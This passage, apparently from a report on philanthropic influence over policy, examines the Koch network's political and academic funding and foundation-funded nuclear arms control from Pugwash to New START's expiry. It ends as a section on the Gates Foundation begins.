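The Institute for Humane Studies, at George Mason University in Virginia, helps libertarian students and scholars with their careers. Cato, founded in 1977, is the country's leading libertarian think tank. Mercatus, which Fink and Charles Koch started, belongs to the first two stages because it teaches students at George Mason and publishes policy recommendations. By 2015, the Koch family foundations had given nearly $150 million to 307 colleges and universities, including $50 million to George Mason, according to a literature review from the Urban Institute.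 Some of the money paid for fellowships, and some for professorships and research centres where former fellows could later work.

The network took longest to get the activist stage right. David Koch ran unsuccessfully for vice president in 1980 as the candidate of the small Libertarian Party. In 1984 the network started Citizens for a Sound Economy to press for lower taxes and less regulation. That group split in a leadership fight in 2004, and the Kochs built Americans for Prosperity (AFP) to replace it.

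Fink's article leaves out election money. KochDocs' *1996 “Structure of Social Change” by Koch Industries Executive VP Richard Fink* (2019), a critical commentary, points out that the Kochs also financed politicians and then used their activist groups to press them to adopt the network's policies. From 2003 the brothers held seminars twice a year for other rich conservatives, where Republican candidates could try to impress them. The first seminar drew 13 people, and later ones drew more than 400, who each gave at least $100,000 a year.

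### The campaign against the Export-Import Bank

The Export-Import Bank is a federal agency that backs loans to foreign buyers of American goods. Boeing, Caterpillar and General Electric get most of the benefit. *The Koch Effect* (Skocpol and Hertel-Fernandez, 2016) traces the Koch network's long campaign to close the bank. The campaign used every stage of Fink's model.

Cato argued in 1980 that companies should export without taxpayers' help. Mercatus and various academics later made the same case, but for thirty years hardly anyone outside libertarian circles took it up. The 2010 elections brought many more conservative Republicans into Congress. In 2012, two outside groups with Koch grants, the Club for Growth and Heritage Action, tried to stop the Export-Import Bank's renewal and lost by a wide margin in the House.

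The Kochs then used their own organisations. AFP paid for advertisements, mailings and phone calls in the districts of House Republicans, and a Koch youth group made cartoons about crony capitalism. In 2015 Congress failed to renew the bank, which could not make new loans from June to December. Business lobbyists saved it by attaching its renewal to a transport bill that Congress could not easily reject.

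The think tanks gave the campaign its arguments, and AFP made it politically risky for Republicans to ignore them. But the arguments went unused for three decades until an election changed Congress, much as Hayek's had until the 1970s. The result was also modest for 35 years of work, because the bank stopped taking new business for only about six months.

### What political scientists measured

Skocpol and Hertel-Fernandez examined whether the Koch network had helped pull the Republican Party to the right. They collected the budgets of national political organisations for 2002 and 2014 and used archived web pages to track where Americans for Prosperity (AFP) employed paid state directors.

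The Republican Party committees' share of the total budget on the right fell from 53% in 2002 to 30% in 2014, while the share of outside funding groups rose from 6% to 26%. Koch organisations accounted for about three-quarters of the budgets of conservative groups founded after 2002. By the end of 2015, the Koch network had 1,200 full-time staff in 107 offices, according to Politico, which Skocpol and Hertel-Fernandez cite. That was about three and a half times the staff of the main national Republican committees.

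AFP was well established before Barack Obama became president, with paid directors in 19 states by the end of 2007. By 2015 it had them in 34 states and claimed almost 2.5 million activists, who did not elect its leaders or set its policies. Headquarters appointed the state directors and moved them around. Staff had to show measurable results, as managers at Koch Industries did. The donors behind the conservative legal movement had been much more willing to accept vague goals.

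About two-thirds of the 58 state directors the political scientists studied had previously worked for Republican campaigns or officeholders, and nearly a third later did so. The political scientists had expected to find career activists pushing the party from outside.

In Tennessee, Andrew Ogles helped Republicans win a supermajority in the state legislature in 2014 and then became AFP's state director. A few months later he led a campaign against the popular Republican governor's plan to expand Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. Hospitals and the state Chamber of Commerce supported the plan. AFP ran radio advertisements and sent canvassers to pressure some of the legislators Ogles had just helped elect, and the plan failed.

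AFP's effect is harder to measure across many states. In 2011, 41% of states with a paid AFP director restricted public employees' bargaining rights, compared with 13% of the others. After adjusting for party control of the state government, union strength and the unemployment rate, Skocpol and Hertel-Fernandez estimated that having a director raised the chance of such a law by 28 percentage points. They called their findings preliminary, so the exact numbers are tentative.

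A more serious problem with the comparison is that AFP chose where to work. It gave up on several liberal states and expanded into very conservative ones. AFP's directors may have helped pass laws, or AFP may have hired directors in states where those laws were already likely to pass. Three control variables aren't enough to tell which happened. Business groups also wanted weaker unions, and Skocpol and Hertel-Fernandez concede that AFP may partly have been "pushing on an open door".

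They found a similar pattern on climate policy. AFP asked members of Congress to pledge to oppose any climate legislation that raised net government revenue. Between 2009–10 and 2013–14, the share of Republicans who had signed rose from 46% to 61% in the House and from 26% to 56% in the Senate. The signers were not simply following local opinion, since an average of 73% of residents in their states and districts supported regulating carbon dioxide as a pollutant. But many signers might have voted against a carbon tax without the pledge.

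The fights over the Export-Import Bank and Medicaid are better evidence of the Koch network's independent influence, because the network opposed business lobbies that Republicans normally listened to. But these are individual cases, and we can't estimate from them how far the Kochs moved the party as a whole.

*When Political Mega-Donors Join Forces* (Hertel-Fernandez, Skocpol and Sclar, 2018) examined why rich liberals had not matched the Koch network by comparing the Koch seminars with the Democracy Alliance, a club of wealthy progressives founded in 2005. The alliance attracted more donors at first and asked more of them: $30,000 a year in dues and at least $200,000 in donations to approved groups. But its members chose which groups to fund and spread their money across many of them, whereas Koch donors funded one centrally run operation that could move quickly to new issues and states.

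The explanation is plausible, but it rests on two groups that differed in other ways, including funding. The Koch seminars raised pledges of just under $300 million in 2014, while the alliance could claim to have directed about $69 million in 2013. Better organisation may have attracted some of the Koch money, so the effects of organisation and money are hard to separate.

### Whose interests the ideas served

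Muehlhauser suspects that neoliberalism succeeded mainly because its policies benefited and flattered big companies and rich people, who could afford to promote it. If so, Hayek's strategy may work less well for a movement whose ideas don't make anyone rich.

The Kochs' work on climate policy fits this claim. Their company refined oil, and their network opposed energy and carbon taxes from the 1990s on. Company lobbyists and the network's political staff worked closely together on some campaigns.

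Defenders of the network can point to causes that had no obvious benefit for the company. Harvard University's *New Koch* (2016) notes that the brothers championed criminal justice reform, and that the journalist Jane Mayer investigated in the New Yorker whether this marked a real change. The network has also opposed farm subsidies, extra highway spending and the Export-Import Bank. *Billionaires against Big Business* (Skocpol, 2016) compared the scorecards on which the Koch network and the US Chamber of Commerce rated members of Congress between 2007 and 2014, and found that the two had moved further apart.

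These disputes show that the Kochs were not simply agents of big business, but they show less about whether the brothers would put principle above their own company. An oil refiner can easily oppose loan guarantees that mostly help Boeing, Caterpillar and General Electric. A better test would be a policy that free-market principles required but that would have cost Koch Industries a lot of money. Neither the bank nor criminal justice reform is a clear example.

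William Schambra, who worked in conservative philanthropy, argued in *How Effective is Conservative Philanthropy?* (Schambra 2006) that wealthy business leaders would have paid for defences of the free market in any case. He thought conservative foundations' unique contribution was to fund the study of the American founding, which had no such patrons. On this view, self-interest helped the movement while making each donor less important. Fewer rich people stand to gain from AI safety policies, so a donor who withdraws may be harder to replace.

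### The George Mason agreements

In April 2018 George Mason University released some of its old donor agreements with the Charles Koch Foundation. A former student, Samantha Parsons, had requested them under freedom of information law. She worked for UnKoch My Campus, a group that campaigns against the foundation's influence on universities. Administrators had denied for years that Koch money affected academic freedom, and some professors had been asking about the terms since 2011.

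According to UnKoch My Campus' *Donor Influence at George Mason Finally Exposed*, the agreements dated from 2003 to 2011 and created economics professorships affiliated with Mercatus. An Associated Press report, published by CBS News as *Documents show ties between Kochs and university*, said the agreements gave the foundation a say in hiring and firing professors in return for millions of dollars. ThinkProgress, a left-leaning outlet, reported that the foundation could appoint members of advisory boards with the power to fire professors who fell short of agreed standards.

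The foundation disputed this. Hardin (2018), in *Statement from John Hardin Regarding the Recent Press Surrounding the Expired Grants*, said reports that it had a say in hiring or firing were "not accurate". According to the Center for Public Integrity, the foundation said it could only recommend candidates, not appoint them. The foundation also said that the agreements had expired and that the professors hired under them had won teaching awards and international recognition.

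Both descriptions could be partly right. A donor has influence if it holds seats on a board that helps choose professors and reviews their work, even if the university signs the contracts. Ángel Cabrera, the university's president, acknowledged that the foundation had "some influence", according to The Conversation, and told the faculty that the agreements did not meet his standards for academic independence.

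A university committee then reviewed hundreds of agreements and found potentially problematic provisions in nearly 30, according to CBS News. Academe Blog's *A Hard-Fought Win for Transparency at GMU* (2019) reported that other donors had also obtained improper terms. The committee said it had found nothing "egregious". UnKoch My Campus' *A Closer Look at GMU's Review of Gift Agreements* (2018) complained that the committee had ignored the centres that mattered most to critics, such as Mercatus.

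In 2019 George Mason University adopted rules that made relevant future agreements easier for the public to see, although older ones could stay private. Its *Gift Acceptance Policy* (George Mason University) does not cover grants, which fall under separate rules. The Charles Koch Foundation said none of its current university agreements gave it a role in selecting or reviewing professors. It has published some of its agreements, including a seven-year one from March 2018 for George Mason's economics department.

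The disputed rights seem to have given the foundation little more than it could have gained by choosing its grantees carefully. Olin had spread law and economics through professors it did not control. At George Mason, the secret terms gave critics a reason to doubt every appointment the foundation had paid for, including good ones. Donations from all sources made up only 6.1% of the university's revenue, according to Nonprofit Quarterly, but new programmes depended on them more heavily than the university as a whole did.

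### Where the network lost the party

The Kochs had spent decades moving Republicans towards smaller government when the party nominated Donald Trump in 2016. Charles Koch said that year that he might support Hillary Clinton. But a network that trains political staff cannot control whom they work for next, and some of the Kochs' former staff supported Trump. Farrell noted in an interview with Skocpol and Hertel-Fernandez that Corey Lewandowski, who had run AFP in New Hampshire, headed Trump's campaign.

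Trump won with promises to restrict trade and immigration. AFP had mostly kept quiet about immigration. Many of its own activists wanted tighter limits, and in conservative states it worked alongside groups that campaigned for them. Staying quiet kept its coalition together on taxes and regulation, but AFP therefore did little to argue against immigration limits, an issue that helped Trump take over the Republican Party.

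The network tried harder to stop Trump in 2024. AFP's super PAC endorsed Nikki Haley for the Republican nomination and stopped spending on her campaign after she lost the primary in South Carolina, her home state. AFP spent more than $157 million on the 2024 elections as a whole, according to Truthdig's *The Koch Network Is Pushing Trump to Accelerate AI, Documents Show*. Trump won and imposed tariffs that the network opposed.

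In a later book chapter, Skocpol described Trump's presidency as an uneasy combination of two separate forces, one from wealthy donors and one from popular movements, according to the Los Angeles Review of Books. AFP had joined the two for some purposes. It could mobilise conservatives against Medicaid expansion or an obscure bank because they were broadly sympathetic and few had strong opinions about the details. But many Republican voters knew what they wanted on trade and immigration, and AFP had never given its activists a way to influence its agenda or much reason to adopt different priorities.

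Under Trump, the network could still help pass economic policies that it and the president both wanted. In 2025 AFP ran a $20 million campaign for his large tax bill and, by its own count, held more than 1,500 meetings with lawmakers and visited nearly 500,000 homes.

Charles Koch has expressed some regret about how partisan his political work became and the divisions he thinks it helped create, according to the book-summary site Shortform's *Richard Fink’s 3-Phase Plan to Take Over Politics in America*. He has tried to work with Democrats on criminal justice and foreign policy, but most of his political spending has continued to go to Republicans.

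### Koch-funded work on AI

The Koch network now works on AI policy, where it opposes much of the regulation that AI safety advocates might want. In March 2025 Americans for Prosperity (AFP) sent comments to the federal office preparing Trump's AI Action Plan. Its analysts objected that states were considering more than 800 proposals to regulate AI, which they said were "couched in fear of the technology". They asked the government not to hinder innovation and to remove rules that slowed the supply of electricity to data centres. When the plan came out in July, the White House published AFP's praise for it.

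Truthdig's account, based on reporting by the climate news site DeSmog, also traces people and money from earlier stages of Fink's model. Dean Ball was a fellow at Mercatus before becoming a White House adviser and helping draft the plan. He then joined the Foundation for American Innovation, whose supporters include the Koch-backed Stand Together Trust. His career shows that a think tank Koch donors had funded for decades had someone ready when a government wanted advice on a new subject, though it doesn't show that those donors dictated any part of the plan.

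The company has a financial interest here too. Koch Inc. (formerly Koch Industries) uses AI in its own operations, and in October 2025 it said its real estate arm was moving into building data centres. More data centres would probably also increase demand for natural gas. AFP's position is also what one would expect from its free-market principles, so its motive is as hard to determine on AI as it was on climate policy.

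Americans for Prosperity (AFP) helped defeat Medicaid expansion in Tennessee even though businesses supported it. A state AI bill could meet the same kind of opposition, even with the industry support that AI safety advocates sometimes hope will make a bill acceptable to Republicans.

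## Foundation-funded nuclear arms control

Nuclear arms control is the effort to limit nuclear weapons and make their use less likely, mainly through agreements between governments. Private donors have paid for much of the expert work behind it since the 1950s. Unlike the Kochs, the foundations that came to lead the field owned no company that would gain from the policies they supported. They also had less power to act alone, because governments held all the weapons. But they could keep experts working outside government, with ideas ready for politicians who wanted them. This worked remarkably well in 1991, but thirty years later the field's largest funder left because it saw no path to its goal.

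### The Pugwash conferences

In 1957 scientists from both sides of the Iron Curtain met in Pugwash, a village in Nova Scotia, to talk informally about nuclear disarmament. This was the first of the Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs. *History of Philanthropy Literature Review* (Karnofsky, 2019) describes how hard the meeting was to pay for. The organisers wrote to wealthy people in several countries and received mostly refusals and small gifts. Two businessmen, Aristotle Onassis and Cyrus Eaton, eventually offered to host a conference, but each wanted to choose the place. The scientists accepted Eaton's offer, and he chose Pugwash, where he had a country lodge.

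Eaton soon became a liability. He was friendly with the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev and received the Lenin Peace Prize in 1960, which gave anticommunists a reason to attack the conferences. He also liked publicity. In September 1960 a news agency quoted him as saying that the next session would be in Moscow because the US State Department would not admit Chinese physicists. According to Sachse, the strongest reaction came from the three Americans on the Pugwash organising committee, not from the government.

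The scientists eventually gave up Eaton's money and then struggled to replace it. In 1963 the American branch thought it needed $50,000 a year, or about $410,000 in 2019 dollars. In most years it made do with roughly half that, and it spent all but $500 of its 1964 income. The Ford Foundation later contributed, at one point giving about $20,000 a year.

Pugwash has a strong claim to influence for an organisation with so small a budget. People closely involved in the negotiations gave its conferences direct credit for two treaties, the 1963 ban on all nuclear tests except those underground and the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences. Mikhail Gorbachev, the last Soviet leader, told Pugwash's founder, Joseph Rotblat, that its scientists had been crucial in shaping his views on nuclear weapons.

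Negotiators know which conversations changed their minds, so their testimony deserves some weight, but they are less able to judge whether the treaties would have failed without Pugwash. Both superpowers had other reasons to want limits after nearly going to war over Cuba in 1962. Karnofsky was impressed, but he doubted that donors could still find such bargains. Total giving has grown much larger since the 1960s, and he thought that leading scientists running such important meetings today would probably have little trouble raising $500,000 a year.

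### Building a community of experts

Pugwash brought scientists together for a few days at a time. In the 1970s the Ford Foundation helped Harvard, Stanford and other universities set up centres where people could work on arms control full-time. The biochemist Paul Doty, a veteran of the Pugwash meetings, founded the one at Harvard.

As relations between the superpowers worsened in the early 1980s, three funders expanded the field. The Ploughshares Fund began in 1981. In 1983, the Carnegie Corporation of New York started a programme called Avoiding Nuclear War. The MacArthur Foundation followed in 1984 and became one of the field's largest funders. It made nearly 2,000 nuclear grants worth about $550 million over four decades, according to its *Four Decades in Pursuit of a More Peaceful World*.

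The new programmes drew people and methods from Pugwash. MacArthur hired its first programme director, Ruth Adams, from the conferences. Carnegie's president, the psychiatrist David Hamburg, had first worked on nuclear risk when he helped organise a 1978 Pugwash meeting on preventing crises. *Case study traits of contributors to a significant policy* describes how he and Jane Wales, an arms control expert from the Carter administration, extended the Pugwash model. American and Soviet scholars met twice a year, once in each country, and younger scholars travelled back and forth between meetings to prepare. Hamburg and Wales also brought experts together with members of Congress from both parties.

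The MacArthur Foundation paid for American scientists and environmentalists to board a Soviet warship carrying cruise missiles and take measurements with Soviet colleagues. John Holdren, a MacArthur board member who later became President Obama's science adviser, doubted that anyone else would have funded the trip. It showed that rivals could inspect each other's weapons at close range, which mattered because treaties depend on verification.

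This was an elite strategy that aimed to influence officials and experts directly. Some people also moved between roles as experts, funders and officials. American Diplomacy's *Foundations Can Play a Role in International Peace and Security* (2010) gives the example of Gary Samore, who received foundation grants, later recommended grants at MacArthur, and then coordinated Obama's policy on weapons of mass destruction. Such careers help ideas reach government, but they also mean that the people judging a field's proposals may be former colleagues of those who wrote them.

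### The Nuclear Freeze

The Nuclear Freeze campaign relied on organising many ordinary supporters. It asked the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. Hundreds of thousands of people, perhaps a million, demonstrated in New York in June 1982. The House of Representatives passed a freeze resolution the following year.

The two governments never agreed to the freeze. The campaign's admirers credit it with changing the political mood, which gave Ronald Reagan more reason to negotiate. The historian Lawrence Wittner, whose work Karnofsky's post cites, goes further and argues that the wider antinuclear movement, including Pugwash, strongly influenced Gorbachev's approach to the Cold War. These claims are harder to check than the experts' claims, because public opinion reaches leaders in many ways and rarely produces documents, such as draft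 treaties, that would show its influence.

Foundations funded some activists as well as experts. A former grantee recalled that MacArthur's early research and writing grants went to academics and to activists, including people who had created and led the Freeze. Krepon's *Time for a Big Philanthropic Bet* describes academics, activists and policy organisations as one community that sometimes bickers. The experts lasted longer than the mass movement. *The Changing Landscape of Nuclear Security Philanthropy* (Toma, 2022) reports that by 2022 the grassroots side consisted of a few groups with little money.

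### From foundation grants to the Nunn-Lugar Act

The experts had their greatest success as the Soviet Union fell apart. Its nuclear weapons were about to end up in four countries: Russia, Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus. In December 1991 the United States agreed to help pay to secure and destroy them under a law usually called the Nunn-Lugar Act, after Senators Sam Nunn, a Democrat, and Richard Lugar, a Republican. Soskis (2013) traced the law's origins in *Nunn-Lugar Report*, written for the organisation that became Open Philanthropy and based on foundation reports, histories and participants' recollections.

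The research began years before the Soviet Union collapsed. MacArthur made seven grants to the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, between 1984 and 1989, the last for $5 million over five years. With this money and support from Carnegie, John Steinbruner of Brookings worked with Ashton Carter at Harvard and William Perry at Stanford on an idea they called cooperative security. They argued that the superpowers could reduce the nuclear danger by helping each other control weapons and being open enough for each side to trust the other.

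Nunn and Lugar already knew these experts. Both senators sat with Hamburg, Perry and Steinbruner on the steering committee of a Carnegie project on preventing the spread of weapons. Carter's group at Harvard wrote a study for the project, *Soviet Nuclear Fission*, on how Soviet control of the arsenal could break down. The study recommended that the United States pay to help keep the weapons safe.

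In August 1991 hardliners tried to overthrow Gorbachev. Nunn visited Moscow soon after the coup failed and returned convinced that Soviet nuclear weapons were in danger. He and Les Aspin, who chaired the House Armed Services Committee, proposed a bill to provide humanitarian aid and help with the weapons. The White House gave them little support, and many members of Congress disliked the idea of sending money to the Soviet Union. Nunn and Aspin withdrew the bill in mid-November.

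Soviet visitors were in Washington at about the same time. One of them, the deputy minister for atomic energy, told senators that his country lacked the money and facilities to store and dismantle its warheads, and asked for help.

On 19 November, six days after Nunn and Aspin gave up, Hamburg brought Carter, Perry and Steinbruner to meet Nunn and Lugar. Carter presented the Harvard study. The senators' staff were working on a similar plan, and Carter stayed to help them draft the bill. Two days later he repeated the briefing at a breakfast for about 16 senators. Before the end of the month the Senate voted 86 to 8 for the new version, which presented the money as spending on American security rather than as foreign aid. President George H. W. Bush signed the act, which provided $400 million, on 12 December.

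In March 1992 Carnegie helped pay for the two senators to visit Russia and Ukraine with colleagues and with Carter, Perry and Hamburg. Congress then widened the programme's powers. Perry and Carter later joined the Defense Department under President Clinton and helped run the programme. By the end of 2009, according to Lugar, it had dismantled or eliminated 7,514 nuclear warheads, 768 intercontinental missiles and 32 nuclear submarines.

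### How much credit the foundations deserve

Congress rejected help for the Soviet Union in mid-November and approved it two weeks later, which Nunn and Lugar called the most abrupt change of opinion they had seen in the Senate. Carter's briefing was one of several changes in between, so the timing alone doesn't show that it caused the reversal. Nunn now had a Republican partner, the bill was narrower, and senators had heard directly from Soviet officials. In a 1999 article, Lugar traced the law to the warnings from Russian leaders.

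It is more believable that foundations sped up the programme than that they created it. Soskis concluded that Nunn might have passed something similar without the study, because he and his staff already cared about the problem, but almost certainly not as quickly. The Soviet Union ceased to exist at the end of December, so even a delay of months could have left some weapons less secure when the risk was greatest.

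A Harvard staff member from the time, interviewed for one of the histories Soskis used, divided the credit similarly. In this person's view, Congress might have had nothing to put in the bill without the study, the scholars needed the senators to turn their ideas into law, and the two groups might not have met without the relationships they had built over the years.

Some of the foundations' own claims go too far. The MacArthur Foundation's *Reflecting on the Origins and Successes of Our Nuclear Grantmaking* dates the first conversations between its experts and the senators to around 1992, after the law had passed. A former MacArthur director linked the work of the foundation's grantees to the fall in the world's warheads from 68,000 to about 12,700, but much of that reduction came from treaties and the end of the Cold War. According to Carnegie Corporation (2010), some analysts also thought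 people had exaggerated the risk of Soviet scientists selling their secrets, partly because the fear helped Russia raise money.

Comparing MacArthur's $5 million with the government's $400 million would overstate the return on the foundations' spending. The resulting ratio of 80 to 1 leaves out what Carnegie spent and years of earlier grants to both universities, and it treats the money as the sole cause of a law that it only helped to pass. Soskis never found a reliable total for the foundations' spending.

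The timing depended on events nobody had planned. In 1988 Hamburg suggested to Gorbachev that the Cold War could end by the turn of the century, and Nunn thought this might be a little optimistic. The foundations had spent the decade preparing for a confrontation between two stable superpowers. Their experts were useful in 1991 because they understood Soviet weapons, knew both Soviet officials and American senators, and could turn quickly to a different problem. Hayek's followers had also waited years for a crisis. The arms controllers' crisis happened to make their ideas attractive to both American parties.

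### Ploughshares and the Iran nuclear deal

The campaign for a nuclear deal with Iran was much more partisan. The Ploughshares Fund is a public charity that raises money from other donors, so it can lobby within limits, while Carnegie and MacArthur generally cannot. In the years before the deal, it made coordinated grants to groups that favoured a negotiated limit on Iran's nuclear programme, including think tanks, arms control organisations and J Street, a liberal pro-Israel group.

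In July 2015, Iran agreed with six world powers to limit its nuclear work and accept inspections in return for relief from sanctions. Most of Congress opposed the deal, but that September Senate Democrats had enough votes to stop opponents from formally rejecting it.

In May 2016 the New York Times Magazine profiled Ben Rhodes, one of President Obama's closest foreign policy aides. Rhodes said the administration had created an "echo chamber" of experts who repeated what it had given them to say, and he named Ploughshares as one of the outside groups it had used. The Associated Press then reported that Ploughshares had given National Public Radio $100,000 in 2015 to support its reporting, including on Iran. Critics of the Iran nuclear deal accused the fund of buying both the experts and the coverage.

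Ploughshares answered that its grantees had supported diplomacy with Iran for years and held their views sincerely, and that it had no say over what journalists reported. The claim about its grantees is convincing, since an arms control organisation would presumably support an arms control agreement whoever funded it. Ploughshares also published its grants, whereas George Mason University kept the terms of its Charles Koch Foundation funding secret for years.

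But the complaint is partly valid even if the experts were sincere. A senator who heard the same argument from a think tank, a pro-Israel group and a former diplomat could reasonably have treated them as three independent opinions, and would have wanted to know that one funder was coordinating them. Rhodes's boast hurt the experts more than the grants did, because it made them look like the administration's messengers and they could do little to prove otherwise.

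The deal lasted less than three years before Trump withdrew the United States in May 2018. The campaign had won enough Democrats to keep Congress from blocking the agreement, but no significant Republican support to protect it from the next president. The Nunn-Lugar Act, by contrast, had votes from both parties. By June 2022, Toma wrote, Iran was only three to six weeks from having enough nuclear material for a bomb.

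### MacArthur's bet on nuclear material

In 2015 the MacArthur Foundation adopted nuclear risk as one of its "Big Bets", large programmes with a time limit. A nuclear weapon needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, so MacArthur set out to end production of these materials and eliminate the stockpiles. According to the foundation, it wanted a more stable system of nuclear treaties and institutions by 2025, and a negotiated agreement on the materials by 2030.

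The foundation paid for policy research, unofficial talks between countries, and training. Tax rules let it fund a project at a group that lobbied, provided that the grant was smaller than the project's non-lobbying costs and none of it was earmarked for lobbying. The Arms Control Association's *'A Blow' to Efforts to Reduce Nuclear Risks* put the total at $104 million in grants to 87 organisations.

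Trump's first election undermined the plan almost at once. MacArthur responded in 2017 by spending more on protecting existing agreements, but it did not significantly change its methods or the results it expected. During the programme, the United States left the Iran nuclear deal, a treaty banning intermediate-range missiles, and the Open Skies Treaty, which allowed surveillance flights.

MacArthur had hired a consulting firm, ORS Impact, to evaluate the programme as it ran. The firm's *Nuclear Challenges* (2020) found that grantees had produced many credible proposals and had kept countries talking when official relations were poor. They had also contributed to several concrete decisions, including closing a plutonium fuel plant in South Carolina and researching whether US Navy submarines could run on uranium unsuitable for bombs. In Finland they had helped advance plans for long-term storage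 of nuclear material.

These gains fell short of the result MacArthur wanted. ORS Impact called most of the progress on treaties "palliative", meaning it slowed a decline without reversing it. The evaluators thought the system of agreements was considerably weaker than when the programme began, and found no "clear line of sight" to a stable one by 2025. Talks on a treaty to stop producing the materials had stalled, and the evaluators doubted that grantees could do much about the causes.

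The evaluators also criticised the plan itself. They could see how research and dialogue led officials to pay attention, but not how that attention would lead nuclear-armed governments to agree. They noted that outside groups can do little more than advise and create room for discussion.

### When the largest funder leaves

In February 2021 MacArthur announced that it would leave the field after a final $30 million programme. It estimated that it had been providing about 45% of foundation funding for non-governmental groups working on nuclear issues. Toma used a database of peace and security grants to estimate the field's private funding at about $47 million a year, of which about $15 million, or roughly a third, came from MacArthur. The two estimates may cover different sets of grants, but even a third is a lot for a field to lose at once.

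Some organisations depended on MacArthur more than the average suggests, because they had few other major funders. The Arms Control Association received $400,000 a year from it in unrestricted support, a quarter of its budget. AI safety groups that try to keep any one funder below half their income are guarding against a similar loss of funding.

Other foundations left the field before MacArthur did. According to *Civil Society and Nuclear Risk Reduction* (Onderco, 2025), the Ford and W. Alton Jones foundations had concluded in the 1990s that charitable money had few chances to change nuclear policy. The Hewlett Foundation ran a nuclear programme from 2008 to 2014. Each departure made the remaining grantees more dependent on the funders that stayed, so MacArthur's dominance was partly a result of other foundations' decisions to leave.

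The closing programme had four aims, and the MacArthur Foundation's *Nuclear Challenges Capstone Evaluation and Learning Synthesis* (2024) rated progress on each:

| Aim | Grants | Grantees | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep core organisations going with flexible money | $12.8 million | 10 | Good |
| Bring new people into the field | $5.5 million | 13 | Mixed |
| Challenge prevailing ideas about deterrence | $4.3 million | 5 | Some |
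| Reduce security risks as nuclear power expands | $3.1 million | 5 | Some |

"Good" progress at the ten core organisations meant that all had tried to raise money and nearly half had found some replacement funding, but most still worried about whether they could continue as before. Training newcomers while withdrawing the money for their jobs was unlikely to work well, and some of them left. A few grantees told the evaluators that women and people of colour who had recently joined the field were the first to leave, because of limited funding and poor working conditions.

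MacArthur's staff told the evaluators that a funder should plan its exit from the start and say clearly what will happen. The evaluation also found that the same people had led the field for decades, and that the field had not built public political power behind its policies. MacArthur shares some responsibility for this lack of public power, because it had favoured experts for most of its time in the field.

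Other donors replaced part of the money. Longview Philanthropy, which advises donors interested in global catastrophic risks, expected in 2022 to give about $10 million a year. Toma estimated that the field would still be about $5 million a year short once MacArthur's closing grants ended, if nothing else changed. In 2024 the evaluators said that MacArthur had been the largest foundation left in the field and that fewer resources were now available. MacArthur still makes occasional small grants. Its *U.S. Pugwash* lists $45,000 in 2025 for young people to attend a Pugwash conference in Japan.

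### The end of New START

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, expired on 5 February 2026. It had restricted each country to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Opponents said that keeping the limits would stop the United States from responding to China's growing arsenal. Rose Gottemoeller, the treaty's chief American negotiator, argued for keeping the limits on Russia for at least another year while the United States prepared for China, according to the Washington Examiner's *Farewell to arms control*.

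In the days after the treaty ended, Lewis and Stein discussed reports of an informal deal to do nothing drastic for six months (*(Just Like) New START is Over*, 2026). No new treaty followed. According to the Russian newspaper Kommersant, Russia had offered to keep the main limits temporarily, but Washington wanted a better agreement that included China (*How the American "Better" Became the Enemy of the Good*, 2026). In late September the Kremlin complained that talks should have started "yesterday" (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*, 2026).

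*Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization* (Blinova, 2026), an article from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, reports that Trump, Vladimir Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen in November and agreed on the need to reduce nuclear risks. They also repeated the old formula that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. The statement matters more because China joined it, but it doesn't limit any weapons.

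In 2022 Toma named three recent policy successes for the nuclear experts: New START, the Iran deal and a series of international summits on securing nuclear material. New START has expired, and the United States has left the Iran deal. The summits ended in 2016, but they helped many countries reduce or give up their stocks of material. Nunn-Lugar left similar physical results, which are harder to undo because a later president can abandon an agreement more easily than restore a dismantled missile. Donors who want lasting effects have some reason to prefer work that eliminates weapons or material, though governments seldom destroy weapons without an agreement first.

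### Whether MacArthur used the wrong measure

Michael Krepon, co-founder of the Stimson Center, a think tank MacArthur had funded, thought the foundation had applied the wrong test. He argued that donors look at what a field makes happen, but that what this field prevents matters just as much. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, and no new country had acquired one for about two decades. Stopping the production of bomb material was one hard problem among many, and he saw every year without a catastrophe as a success for the people working to prevent one.

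Krepon's argument explains why the work might be valuable, but a foundation can't use it to choose between grants. By his test, the grants succeed if nuclear war doesn't happen, whether or not they helped. Deterrence, cautious leaders and luck could also explain a year without nuclear war.

MacArthur's test, by contrast, was clear enough to show failure, but passing it required agreement among governments, which its grantees could do little more than advise. Missing such a target is weak evidence about whether the field as a whole was worth funding. MacArthur seems to have recognised this, because it warned against using the evaluation as a verdict on the nuclear field or on grantees' work in general. It then left the field, and the Arms Control Association found it puzzling that the board had not chosen a more achievable goal instead.

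The evaluation was probably not the only reason. MacArthur's new president, John Palfrey, was reviewing its priorities, and its lead nuclear grantmaker had left for another foundation. Palfrey later defended closing programmes in general, telling Inside Philanthropy in *MacArthur's Big Bets Are Winding Down* that a foundation that never ends anything cannot respond to a changing world or support new kinds of grantees. That is a legitimate reason to leave, but it is different from finding that the work had failed.

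MacArthur's measure was fair for the Big Bet, but it is a poor guide to the field's value. An evaluator who visited Carnegie's programme in 1988 would have found meetings, papers and friendly relations with Soviet scientists, but no clear path from these to a law on dismantling Soviet weapons. A more useful test is whether officials turn to people in the field when an opportunity appears, and whether those people have something workable to offer. MacArthur's grantees did fairly well by that standard, as they often had relevant advice ready when governments were making decisions about nuclear material.

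Being ready can also become an excuse for funding the same organisations forever. An opening like the one in 1991 may come once in a generation, and donors have to decide how much to pay while they wait. Onderco and a colleague interviewed more than 40 people who work on nuclear issues, in a Carnegie-funded project. Onderco leaned towards "not really" on whether outside groups had directly reduced the risk of nuclear use in this century, but he was more positive about their success in building networks and bringing in new voices. Similar results preceded Nunn-Lugar, but in 1991 the experts also had two powerful senators who wanted to use them.

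## The Gates Foundation and global health

The Gates Foundation, the private foundation of Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates, had enough money to carry out much of what it recommended, whereas nuclear experts had to rely on governments to dismantle warheads. It paid for vaccines, helped create international organisations to distribute them, and pressed governments to supply much of the remaining funding. In 2024 it was the third-largest source of health aid, behind the United States and Germany, according to *The Gates Foundation’s network diplomacy in European donor countries* (de Bengy Puyvallée, Storeng and Rushton, 2025).

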